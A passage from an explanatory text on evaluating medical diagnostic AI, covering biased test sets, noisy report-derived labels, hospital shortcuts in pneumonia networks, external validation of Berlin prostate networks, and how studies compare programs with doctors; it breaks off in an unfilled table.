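Few available image collections had many patients with dark skin. *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022) describes a test of three programs, one of them modelled on the Stanford network, on 656 images. The images covered a range of skin tones, and every diagnosis came from pathology. The programs' AUCs were 27% to 36% lower than in their original tests. A 30% fall from 0.90 would leave 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. All three programs did worse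 on dark skin and on uncommon diseases.

Skin tone accounts for only part of the fall, because the new collection also had rarer diseases and came from a different source. When the researchers trained the programs further on some of the new images, the gap in performance between light and dark skin closed. This suggests that the gap came largely from the original training images rather than from a limit on what photographs of dark skin can show. The test was still internal, because the added training images and the test images came from the same collection.

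Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin and uncommon diseases when their diagnoses were checked against pathology. They often label the images for such programs, so the invented example of the unpigmented melanomas has a real counterpart. A network trained and tested on dermatologists' labels could copy their mistakes on dark skin and have them scored as correct.

### Chest X-rays and the labels taken from reports

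A deep network needs many thousands of labelled images, and radiologists' time is expensive. In 2017, Wang, Peng and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health released a collection, now known as ChestX-ray14, of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Instead of having radiologists label the images, they used software that searched the radiologists' written reports for 14 findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung, and turned each mention into a label. The team expected the labels to be more than 90% accurate.

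The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner looked at samples of the images. In *Exploring Large-scale Public Medical Image Datasets* (2020), he reported that labels marking a finding as present were right less often than the documentation indicated, mostly by 10 to 30 percentage points.

Both sides could have measured correctly, because the NIH team checked whether its software had extracted the labels correctly from the reports, while Oakden-Rayner checked whether the labels matched the images. A report is written for another doctor, so it may leave out a finding that everyone already knows about, or mention pneumonia because the patient has a fever and a cough. Oakden-Rayner's comparison is the relevant one for a program that is given only the image.

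Defenders of automatic labels correctly point out that a network can learn well from labels with errors, provided that the errors are fairly random and there are many training images. In testing, however, wrong labels distort the score however many images there are. In 2017, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues trained CheXNet, a network for detecting pneumonia, on the automatic labels but compared it with radiologists on 420 images that four radiologists had labelled afresh.

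That was an improvement, but the four radiologists agreed poorly. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each one against the others with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is 1 for perfect agreement. The radiologists averaged 0.39 and the network 0.44. Doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms and blood tests as well as an X-ray, so radiologists who see only the X-ray may be unable to tell who has it. A slightly higher score against their labels is weak evidence that a program detects pneumonia.

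Spectrum bias affected these images as well. Most of the patients with a collapsed lung in ChestX-ray14 already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues found that a network had an AUC of 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The patients without a drain are the ones for whom an alert would be useful, and the overall AUC of 0.87 overstates how well the network did on them.

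### The case for starting with clear cases

Developers had practical reasons for using curated cases. A consecutive series is slow and expensive, and finding 100 patients with a disease that affects one person in a thousand takes 100,000 people. In *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues say they felt compelled to use a case-control design for this reason when they evaluated hearing tests for children starting school. They note that methodologists advise against this design except for the first evaluation of a test.

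Testing on clear-cut cases works well for a first evaluation. If a network can't tell melanomas from moles in sharp, well-lit photographs, there is no point in trying it on blurred ones, and the developers have found this out cheaply. The nested case-control study is a compromise. Researchers start with a defined group of patients with suspected disease, then analyse all those who had it and a random sample of those who did not. This keeps the doubtful cases and costs less than analysing everyone.

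A feasibility test on curated cases is useful mainly because a program might fail it, but it doesn't measure how accurate the program will be in clinical use. Anyone who defends curated cases on this ground accepts that the resulting sensitivity and specificity apply only to those cases, and that the program must be tested on consecutive patients before doctors rely on it.

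## Tests on patients from other hospitals

A careful study of consecutive patients at one hospital measures how accurate a program is at that hospital. Other hospitals have different patients, scanners, laboratories and diagnostic habits, so the program may be more or less accurate there. External validation tests this by running the finished program, unchanged, on patients from another period, place or setting.

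The word "validation" in a paper doesn't necessarily mean that the program was tested on patients from other hospitals. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* that imaging researchers used the word both for tuning a program during development and for testing the finished one.

### Another period, another place, another setting

Temporal validation tests a model on later patients from the same hospital. It is easy to do because the developers already have access to the records, and it can reveal changes in the patients or the machines. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) describe a network that recognises COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original collection and 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution, which ran eleven months longer.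 The two periods overlapped, so changes over time may not explain the whole drop.

Geographic validation runs the program at another hospital, where nearly everything may differ at once, so it is usually the harder test. One network for wrist fractures had an AUC of 0.967 in development and 0.975 on X-rays taken at the same hospital a few months later. Another team's two wrist models had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.96 on the team's own images but 0.80 and 0.89 on images from elsewhere. The AUC doesn't always fall, though. A network for elbow fractures had an AUC of 0.976 at its original hospital and 0.992 on 95 patients at a second hospital.

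A program can also move to a different level of care, for example from a specialist clinic to screening. This may change the mix of patients more than a move to a specialist clinic in another country would, because family doctors choose which patients to refer to specialists.

Who runs the test also matters. Developers who test their own program can choose the second hospital and decide not to publish a poor result. An independent team has less reason to want the program to succeed, but it may not know how to use the program properly or may have a rival program.

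### The Berlin prostate networks

Doctors use the blood level of PSA to decide which men need a biopsy for prostate cancer, but many men with a raised level do not have cancer. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, Stephan and colleagues built several small neural networks to reduce unnecessary biopsies. The networks use a man's age, the size of his prostate, the result of a rectal examination, his total PSA, and the percentage of that PSA that is unbound, or "free". A low percentage suggests cancer. The team put one network, ProstataClass, online for doctors to use.

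The results were very good on the developers' own patients. *An artificial neural network for five different assay systems of prostate-specific antigen* (Stephan, Cammann and colleagues, 2008) reported AUCs of 0.88 to 0.90 in 780 men.

An independent Dutch team then tested ProstataClass on 165 men who were having biopsies (Meijer, Gemen and colleagues, 2009, *The value of an artificial neural network in the decision-making*). The biopsies found cancer in 53 men, 19 of whom (36%) the network had classified as "no risk". The AUC was 0.63 for first biopsies in men with a PSA between 2 and 10, 0.88 for first biopsies in men with a higher PSA, and 0.57 for repeat biopsies in men with a higher PSA. These figures are very imprecise because only 165 men were split among four groups. The team concluded that the network was not reliable enough for their outpatient clinic.

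The developers took part in another test, at a hospital in Bad Saarow, and it was also disappointing. Ecke, Hallmann and colleagues (2012), in *External Validation of an Artificial Neural Network and Two Nomograms*, found that the network had an AUC of 0.694 in 282 men, not significantly different from the 0.669 for the percentage of free PSA alone. At a cut-off that caught 95% of the cancers, the network would have spared about 19% of the men without cancer a biopsy, compared with 13% for the percentage of free PSA.

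Ecke and colleagues also published a comparison of the two groups of men, which goes a long way towards explaining the fall.

| | Developers' patients (798 men) | Bad Saarow (282 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Had cancer | 58.6% | 35.8% |
| Range of total PSA (ng/mL) | 0.5 to 27 | 4 to 10 |
| Suspicious finger examination, among men with cancer | 60.7% | 36.6% |
| Suspicious finger examination, among men without cancer | 9.1% | 16.6% |
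| AUC of total PSA alone | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| AUC of free PSA percentage alone | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The first reason is case mix, meaning the range of patients and how severe their disease is. The developers' group included men with very high or very low PSA, who are easier to classify. At Bad Saarow, all the men had a PSA between 4 and 10, and within that range PSA was no better than chance at identifying cancer. The finger examination was also less informative there. Among the developers' patients, a suspicious finding was almost seven times as common in men with cancer as in men without it, but at Bad Saarow it was only about twice as common. The developers had fitted the network's weights to the stronger relationship.

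The second reason is how common the disease was, which affects calibration. Suppose the network's output for a man is a 50% risk, or odds of 1 to 1. The developers' group had 468 men with cancer and 330 without, while Bad Saarow had 101 and 181. If the groups differed in no other way, the correct odds for the same man at Bad Saarow would be

$$1 \times \frac{101/181}{468/330} \approx 0.39$$

which is a risk of 28%. The network did overestimate the risk at Bad Saarow. Had this been the only problem, the AUC would have stayed the same, and a simple adjustment of the outputs would have fixed it. A change in case mix is harder to repair, because the inputs themselves may carry less information about the new patients.

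Measurement also caused problems, because PSA assays (laboratory methods) from different companies give different numbers for the same blood. Stephan and colleagues measured their 780 men with five assays, and the median free percentage ranged from 11.2% with one to 17.4% with another. When they trained a separate network for each assay, the AUCs were almost identical but the outputs for individual men differed markedly, so a cut-off chosen for one network may be wrong for another. *Assay-specific artificial neural networks for five different PSA assays* (Stephan, Xu and colleagues, 2007) compared networks for particular assays with a network built on a single assay, using data from 4,480 men at five centres. The assay-specific networks mostly did better.

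Researchers disagreed about how the PSA assay affected another independent test. In *Initial biopsy outcome prediction*, Chun, Graefen and colleagues (2007) compared an earlier Berlin network with a nomogram, a chart that turns a statistical model into a points score, in 3,980 men. They reported that the network was 67% accurate and the nomogram 71%, and that the network underestimated how often men had cancer. One of the nomogram's developers was an author of the comparison. Ecke and colleagues, who included Stephan, later wrote that the network's AUC was 0.737 after accounting for the PSA assay, which would put it slightly ahead of the nomogram.

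The objection is plausible, because the developers had built that network with the assay that gave the lowest percentages of free PSA of those they compared. Another assay would usually make a man's free PSA look higher and his cancer risk lower, which would produce the underestimate that Chun and colleagues found. But a doctor who enters the local laboratory's result without checking the assay will make the same mistake, so the lower figure may be the better guide to how the network would have performed in ordinary use.

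*Comparison of Two Different Artificial Neural Networks for Prostate Biopsy Indication* (Lein, Jung and colleagues, 2007) tested two networks on patients from both Finland and Berlin, which separates the effect of the patients from the effect of the program. One network was trained on 656 Finnish men from a screening programme, and the other on 606 men in Berlin whom doctors had referred to urologists. Both networks had an AUC of 0.83 on the referred men. On the Finnish men, their AUCs were 0.745 and 0.736, not significantly higher than the 0.725 for the free PSA percentage alone.

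The Finnish network therefore did better on the other team's patients than on its own, which makes sense if the referred men were easier to diagnose. A good external result doesn't always show that a program works well at other hospitals, because the patients in the external test may have been easier to diagnose than the original ones.

### A pneumonia network that recognised the hospital

It is possible to work out why a network with five inputs went wrong. This is harder for a network that reads images, which has millions of weights and thousands of pixels as input. It may use a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it, such as the rulers beside suspicious moles.

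Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet, the pneumonia-detection model, to test it on patients from other hospitals. They had 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one version on NIH patients, one on Mount Sinai patients and one on both, and kept separate patients for testing. The table gives the AUCs for pneumonia.

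| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH and Mount Sinai each did significantly worse at the other hospital. Zech and colleagues also tested the third network on patients from both hospitals. Its AUC was 0.931 when the two groups were mixed together, but only 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone.

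This is possible because the AUC compares every patient who has pneumonia with every patient who doesn't, including pairs from different hospitals. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test group were therefore from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other patients were from NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have an AUC equal to the average of these two shares, about 0.86. Zech and colleagues ranked the patients this way and got 0.861, which was higher than the AUC of any of their networks within a single hospital.

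To use this shortcut, a network has to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. Removing the markers would not have been enough, because other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each sufficient to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in the machines, image processing or file compression may have left traces throughout the image.

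These results show that a network could have used the hospital as a shortcut. To find out whether it did, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Each group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied between groups.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
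|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the network did equally well on new patients from those hospitals and on patients in Indiana. As the difference in pneumonia rates between the training hospitals grew, its score on new patients from those hospitals rose and its score in Indiana tended to fall. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, because the total number of patients and the overall share with pneumonia stayed the same.

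The hospital was a useful predictor because patients at Mount Sinai were more likely to have a positive label, but a doctor there already knows which hospital the patient is in. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for people too ill to go to the radiology department. But some of the difference in positive labels may have come from the software that labelled these images, which counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

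The AUC also doesn't show how poorly a network can perform at a particular cut-off. For each test, Zech and colleagues chose the cut-off that would catch about 95% of the pneumonia cases. The network trained at Mount Sinai then had a specificity of 43% there, 17.5% at NIH and 9% in Indiana, where it would have flagged 91 of every 100 people without pneumonia. Its AUC in Indiana, 0.756, was not significantly lower than the 0.802 at Mount Sinai. The 9% figure is uncertain because the Indiana collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, and a few unusual ones could have moved the cut-off a long way.

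### How often researchers tested programs elsewhere

*Design Characteristics of Studies Reporting the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2019) gives the most direct count for the end of the period. It reviewed 516 studies, published between January and mid-August 2018, of programs that made diagnoses from medical images. Only 31 (6%) included external validation.

The reviewers then checked those 31 studies for three recommended features: enrolling patients with suspected disease instead of separate groups of sick and healthy people, using more than one hospital, and collecting the data prospectively, meaning for the purpose of the test. None had all three. Studies in medical journals did no better than those in technical journals.

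Ridley reports in *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation* that the reviewers did not mean to condemn the other studies, since some researchers only want to show that a method is feasible.

Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found a higher share. Of the 535 papers they reviewed on deep learning in radiology from 2015 to 2019, 109 (20%) had tested the program on data from outside institutions, and another 60 had used public data as their external test. The two reviews cover quite different papers. Kelly and colleagues included only about 170 papers from all of 2018, so their criteria must have been much narrower. The most common task in their sample was outlining organs or tumours, which is not diagnosis.

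Kelly and colleagues note that 84 of the 109 outside tests came from 2018 and 2019, but the total number of papers was growing about as fast. By their yearly counts, about 19% of papers up to 2017 had an outside test, compared with about 21% in 2018 and 2019.

The lowest figure comes from medical informatics. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched nine leading journals for articles on machine learning from 2010 to 2023. Of 6,459 articles, 239 (3.7%) mentioned external validation, seven of them from 2010 to 2018 and 232 from 2019 to 2023.

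The figure probably underestimates how many programs had an external test. Marconi and Cabitza counted an article only if "external validation", "externally" or "external dataset" appeared in its title, abstract or keywords. They would have missed a paper that described its test in the methods section, or called it an "independent cohort". They also did not exclude reviews, editorials or papers with no diagnostic program, so many of the 6,459 articles had nothing to validate. On the other hand, the search could have counted abstracts that only said external validation was needed. The differences between journals are still informative, because the search was the same for all of them. The share was 21.8% in *Lancet Digital Health* and 0.9% in the *Journal of Medical Systems*.

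More recent reviews of individual fields suggest that external testing has become more common but is still far from routine. Only four of 36 fracture networks published by October 2020 had any external test. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis*, a 2026 review, found external tests in 11 of 40 studies and a prospective test in one. *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy* (2025), on a common skin cancer, found one external test among 15 studies, and that test used 200 patients or images. *Artificial intelligence in spine care* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 53%, but cites only eight studies to support it, so it is hard to know how reliable the figure is.

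External validation is also uncommon for prognostic programs, which predict how patients will fare. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of such programs in intensive care. Of these studies, 84 (15%) included external validation, and many of those relied on the same two American databases.

### How much accuracy changed

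Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 studies that had both internal and external results, covering 86 programs. Performance fell at least slightly for 70 of them (81%). AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* gives the full spread as percentages, which correspond to these numbers:

| Change in AUC on outside patients | Programs |
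|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 |

Nearly half the programs were about as accurate at other hospitals as at their own, and about a quarter were much less accurate. When a program's AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the share of pairs in which it ranks a healthy patient above a diseased one rises from one in ten to one in five.

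In the 77 studies where Kelly and colleagues could compare internal and external results, performance was 6% lower on average on external data, with changes ranging from a 4% rise to a 44% fall. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that the AUC of the prognostic programs in intensive care fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in about half the cases.

Averages like these don't much help a hospital that is considering one particular program. Yu, Mohajer and Eng looked for study characteristics associated with a larger or smaller fall in performance and found none. According to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, even the number of patients and hospitals in the development data made no significant difference. Varied training data may still help, since 86 programs for different diseases may be too few and too mixed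 to reveal a moderate effect. But a large training set can't replace testing the program on patients from other hospitals.

*Inconsistent Performance of Deep Learning Models on Mammogram Classification* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reported some of the worst results. It tested six networks for reading mammograms, three published by other researchers and three built by the team. The published networks had reported AUCs of 0.88 to 0.95, and the team's own scored 0.71 to 0.79 on the same validation data. On three other collections of mammograms, the AUCs of all six fell between 0.44, which is slightly worse than guessing, and 0.65, which is still poor.

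A program's score can fall at a new hospital because its internal score was too high. This happens if the developers overfitted, let test data leak into training, or tried many networks and picked the one that happened to score best on the test data. The score would then also have fallen on new patients at the original hospital. An external test measures the combined effect of these errors and of real differences between hospitals. A doctor deciding whether to trust the published figure needs only the combined effect, but a developer trying to repair the program needs to know how much each contributed. Testing on later patients from the original hospital can help to separate them.

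Published results may also be better than typical ones. Most developers never tested their programs elsewhere, and those who did may have been less likely to publish a failure. Kelly and colleagues suspected such publication bias because so many results were high, with 60 of the 77 studies reporting a fall of 10% or less. Rockenschaub and colleagues found no obvious sign of it in intensive care, but such checks can only detect gaps in the pattern of published results. They can't show how the untested programs would have done at a second hospital. The average fall for all programs of the period could well be larger than the reviews suggest.

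### External tests that prove little

External validation can be too small to support a conclusion. Suppose a program correctly diagnoses all 11 patients in a test at a second hospital. Its measured accuracy is 100%, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for $n$ correct answers out of $n$ is

$$0.025^{1/n}$$

If a program diagnoses all 11 test patients correctly, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 72%. A program that is right 80% of the time would get all 11 right in about one test out of 12. With 100 correct answers out of 100, the lower end rises to 96%.

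The number of diseased patients in an external test often matters more than the total number of patients. The Indiana test of the pneumonia network had 3,807 X-rays but only 39 cases of pneumonia. The NIH-trained network's AUC was 0.725 there and 0.750 on NIH X-rays. Zech and colleagues called the two comparable, but the confidence interval in Indiana ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the results are compatible with a fall of 0.10 or a rise. A large p-value in a small external test is weak evidence that a program works equally well in both places. In the studies reviewed by Yu, Mohajer and Eng, the external test groups were significantly smaller than the development groups.

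Cases from other hospitals can also be too easy to diagnose. The program that improved most on outside data in that review had been tested on a public collection of breast ultrasound images, which its developers found to contain very straightforward examples. Yu, Mohajer and Eng warn that such a result could mislead readers into thinking a program generalises well. Testing on clear cases from a second hospital repeats the spectrum bias of the original study.

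External validation misses some shortcuts because hospitals everywhere follow the same practice. For example, a network that detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs may pass a test in Indiana as well as in New York. Zech and colleagues point out that a program may therefore generalise well but have little clinical value.

### Repeating the test at every hospital

The Berlin network had AUCs ranging from below 0.65 to almost 0.90 in different groups of men. It is hard to say which of these is its true accuracy, and some methodologists argue that the question makes no sense because no model is ever validated once and for all. Each test measures how well the program works for certain patients, with certain equipment, at a certain time, so good results at some hospitals don't guarantee a good result at the next. Even at a hospital where the program has done well, its performance may change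 if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients.

Some researchers have therefore proposed repeated local validation. Each hospital would test the program on its own patients before using it, then again at intervals and after any major change. The hospital would learn how well the program works there, which is what it needs to know. Developers could also build a program for one hospital, tuned to its laboratory and patients, without having to show that it works anywhere else.

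Zech and colleagues give a reason to doubt that last part. Their network could tell X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used different manufacturers' machines, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%. A program trained and tested at Mount Sinai could therefore raise its score by recognizing the department, and in a local test this would look like better diagnosis. Testing at a varied group of other hospitals is more likely to expose the problem.

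Local validation also needs a lot of patients with known diagnoses. A hospital needs about 138 people with the disease to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points. If pneumonia is present in 1% of X-rays, as in Indiana, the hospital has to collect nearly 14,000 X-rays and have someone establish the diagnosis for each. At Mount Sinai's rate of 34%, about 400 would be enough. A small hospital screening for a rare disease might need years for one round of testing, and by then the equipment could have changed again.

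Marconi and Cabitza recommend repeated external validation, and they want journals in their field to publish only studies that include an external test and report the uncertainty of their results. They accept that the journals would probably receive far fewer papers. A strict rule would also exclude honest feasibility studies. Requiring such studies to state in the abstract that the program has not been tested elsewhere would deal with much of the problem and still allow journals to publish them.

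Local testing is most worthwhile for a program that has already done well at several other hospitals. If it has failed at most of them, a hospital has little reason to spend money finding out whether it would be the exception. Testing elsewhere first also spares each hospital from discovering the same fault on its own patients. But a hospital that adopts a program because of those results still has to check the program's cut-off and calibration on its own patients, since these were often wrong even where the AUC held up.

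## Comparisons with doctors and with simpler statistical models

A program with an AUC of 0.80 at every hospital might still be less accurate than the doctors there, or no better than a formula with three inputs. Developers therefore compared their programs with doctors, older statistical models, or both.

The comparisons with doctors attracted the most attention. *Radiologists versus Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* says the Stanford skin network performed on par with 21 dermatologists, and concludes that it classifies skin cancer with a human level of competence. But those dermatologists were choosing between two answers for each image, which is a small part of what they do in a clinic. In Chief Healthcare Executive's *AI Is as Effective as Humans at Diagnosing Disease* (2019), the radiologist Tessa Cook asked how anyone could know whether a model is better than a human if researchers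 can't agree on what it means to agree.

### What a fair comparison requires

The program and the doctors should judge the same cases. Otherwise one side may get easier patients, and this spectrum bias can create an apparent difference where there is none. The doctors should also be different people from those who set the reference standard, because doctors who helped decide the right answers are partly being marked against their own opinions. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) excluded studies that broke this rule from *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, their review of deep networks for medical images.

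A study should compare the AI with enough doctors to represent their profession, because specialists differ a great deal. Suppose the sensitivities of individual dermatologists have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The average of four dermatologists could then differ from the profession's average by ten points, even with an unlimited number of cases. With 21 dermatologists, the margin shrinks to about four points.

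The doctors' experience should match the study's claim. If four specialists detect 90% of cancers and six trainees detect 75%, the group averages 81%. A program that detects 85% would beat the group average but still do worse than the specialists. *Diagnosis of Oral Cancer With Deep Learning* describes a better design, in which Ye and colleagues gave separate results for senior, intermediate and student readers, and for readers from dental, general and community hospitals.

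Doctors normally know a patient's age, symptoms and history. A study that withholds these gives doctors the same information as most image programs, which receive only the pixels. But the result then applies only to reading isolated images, and a hospital considering relying on the program needs to know how well its doctors do with their usual information. That information could make a large difference for pneumonia, where the X-ray is only part of the evidence.

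Developers should fix the program's threshold before the test. A doctor's answers give a single sensitivity and specificity, but a program's sensitivity and specificity depend on its threshold. Developers who have seen the test results can pick the threshold that makes the program compare best with the doctor.

Averaging the doctors' results can also make a program look better than it is. In this invented example, two doctors and a program are equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones, but one doctor refers patients much more readily than the other.

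| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who refers readily | 95% | 60% |
| Doctor who refers rarely | 60% | 95% |
| Average of the two doctors | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Program with a threshold in between | 83% | 83% |

The program's figures come from assuming that the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width. The program and both doctors lie on the same ROC curve, with an AUC of 0.91, but the average of the doctors' two points falls below the curve because it bulges upward. The program therefore seems to beat the doctors' average by more than five percentage points on both sensitivity and specificity.

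Finally, the researchers need to decide in advance how much worse a program could be and still count as equal. If this margin is $\delta$, and $s_P$ and $s_D$ are the sensitivities of the program and the doctors, they can call the program "as sensitive as a doctor" if

$$\text{the lower end of the 95\% interval for } (s_P - s_D) \text{ is above } -\delta$$

A p-value above 0.05 is not enough, especially in a small study. Suppose the program and a doctor are equally sensitive but disagree about 10% of the diseased patients. To have an 80% chance of confirming equality within five points, researchers need about

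$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.10}{0.05^2} \approx 314$$

diseased patients. In the 81 studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed, the median test set had 337 cases and the median share with the disease was 44%, so a typical study had about 150. Only 14 of the 81 reported calculating how many cases they needed.

### Fourteen studies with a shared external test

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies from January 2012 to June 2019 that compared deep networks with health professionals on medical images. It included 82 studies from 31,587 records. Of the 82 studies, 25 tested the network on an external sample, and 14 of those 25 had professionals judge the same sample.

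The pooled results of the 14 studies were very close:

| | Deep networks (95% interval) | Health professionals (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.0% (83.0 to 90.2) | 86.4% (79.9 to 91.0) |
| Specificity | 92.5% (85.1 to 96.4) | 90.5% (80.6 to 95.7) |

Liu and colleagues described doctors and networks as equivalent, which is too strong by the test above. If the two columns are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from about 6 points in the doctors' favour to 7 in the networks' favour. For specificity, it runs from about 7 points in the doctors' favour to 11 in the networks' favour. The real intervals may be narrower because both sides judged the same images, but the published figures aren't precise enough to show that the two are within five points of each other. The reviewers also used only the most accurate results from each study.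 This favours whichever side had more attempts, and developers often tried several networks.

The reviewers also called the scarcity of external tests and shared samples a major finding, and wrote that poor reporting made the accuracy figures hard to interpret reliably. The University of Birmingham's *Artificial intelligence may be as effective as health professionals at diagnosing disease* (2019) adds that only four studies gave the professionals the extra clinical information they would normally have. It quotes Alastair Denniston, one of the reviewers, as saying that less than 1% of over 20,500 articles were robust enough for independent reviewers to have high confidence in their claims. That percentage makes the field look worse than it was, because most of the articles in a broad search do not compare AI with doctors. The more useful figure is 14 out of 82 studies, or 17%.

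### How 81 papers described their results

Nagendran and colleagues covered almost the same period, so their review is largely a second look at the same literature and not independent confirmation. They required at least one human reader to be an expert, and they did not pool the results because the diseases and tasks varied too much. A few of the 81 studies were prognostic.

Nine of the 81 studies were prospective, and six of those tested the network in a working clinic. The median study had five human readers, four of them experts. In 33 studies, the readers saw only the image. Nagendran and colleagues rated 58 of the 81 studies (72%) at high risk of bias using PROBAST, a checklist for studies of prediction models. The faults were mostly in the analysis, such as too few participants or no allowance for overfitting. The reviewers acknowledge that such ratings are partly subjective and that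 PROBAST was designed with conventional models in mind, but a test set with too few patients is a problem for any kind of model.

The papers' abstracts were much more confident than these designs would justify:

| How the abstract described the network | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better than clinicians | 23 |
| Comparable or better | 13 |
| Comparable | 25 |
| Able to help clinicians do better | 14 |
| Not better | 2 |
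| No specific comparison | 4 |

Nine abstracts mentioned a need for prospective trials, but none of the 23 that claimed superiority did. Only 31 of the 81 papers called for further prospective work in the discussion, where there is more room than in an abstract. Seven suggested that doctors could already use the network, but only two of these had tested it prospectively in a clinic. The abstract of one retrospective study gave a web address where patients could upload their own eye scans.

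A randomised trial by Lin, Li and colleagues (2019), which Nagendran and colleagues summarise, shows what can happen when such a program reaches a clinic. It enrolled 350 children at eye clinics in China. A program or a senior consultant assessed each child for cataract (clouding of the lens) and recommended surgery or follow-up. In an earlier test without randomisation, the program had been right in 98% of diagnoses and 93% of treatment recommendations. In the trial, those figures fell to 87% and 71%, compared with 99% and 97% for the consultants. The program's specificity for treatment recommendations was 44%, which would mean that it recommended surgery for more than half of the children who did not need it. It took 2.8 minutes per diagnosis, compared with 8.5 for the consultants, and patients were slightly more satisfied with it.

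One program's failure shows that near-perfect accuracy in an earlier test can be very misleading about how a program will compare with specialists in a clinic. The other programs would not necessarily have failed too.

Later comparisons have often involved more doctors. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review of cancer programs, found an average of 12 clinicians per model, with a range of 1 to 109. There is still little evidence for rarer conditions. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* (2026) found only four studies, with 13 clinicians in total, that compared programs with doctors at detecting a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The programs had a pooled sensitivity of 93%, compared with 79% for the clinicians. But the 95% interval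 for the clinicians' AUC ranged from 0.18, far worse than guessing, to 1.00, which is perfect.

### Doctors working with the program

Most hospitals would have doctors use the program rather than replace doctors with it. The relevant comparison is therefore between doctors with and without the program. Testing the program against them is a poor way to predict how well doctors would perform when using it.

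Suppose a doctor and a program each detect 80 of 100 cancers. If they miss the same 20, the program can't help the doctor find more. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about four cancers, so a doctor who acted on every alarm from either would detect about 96. But that doctor would also act on both sets of false alarms, and with a specificity of 90% each, would clear only 81% of the healthy patients. Even a program that is less accurate than the doctor can be useful if it makes different mistakes and the doctor can recognise which of its alarms are wrong.

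*Unassisted Clinicians Versus Deep Learning–Assisted Clinicians in Image-Based Cancer Diagnostics* pooled 25 studies of doctors diagnosing cancer from images with and without a deep network. With the network, sensitivity rose from 83% to 88% and specificity from 86% to 88%. If 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, that means five more cancers detected and 18 fewer false alarms. Such gains are more relevant to clinical use than a finding that a program performs as well as a doctor, but they still come from tests of diagnosis, and doctors may give the program more or less attention in everyday practice.

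### Neural networks against regression

A program may also fail to outperform a much simpler method. At Bad Saarow, the Berlin prostate network was not significantly better than a single blood measurement. For programs with a modest number of inputs, the natural comparison is with logistic regression. A small neural network differs from it mainly in having a hidden layer, which helps only if the data contain curved relationships or combined effects of inputs that the regression leaves out.

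Sargent (2001) reviewed 28 studies that had compared neural networks with standard statistical methods on more than 200 patients each.

| | Network better | Similar | Regression better |
|---|---|---|---|
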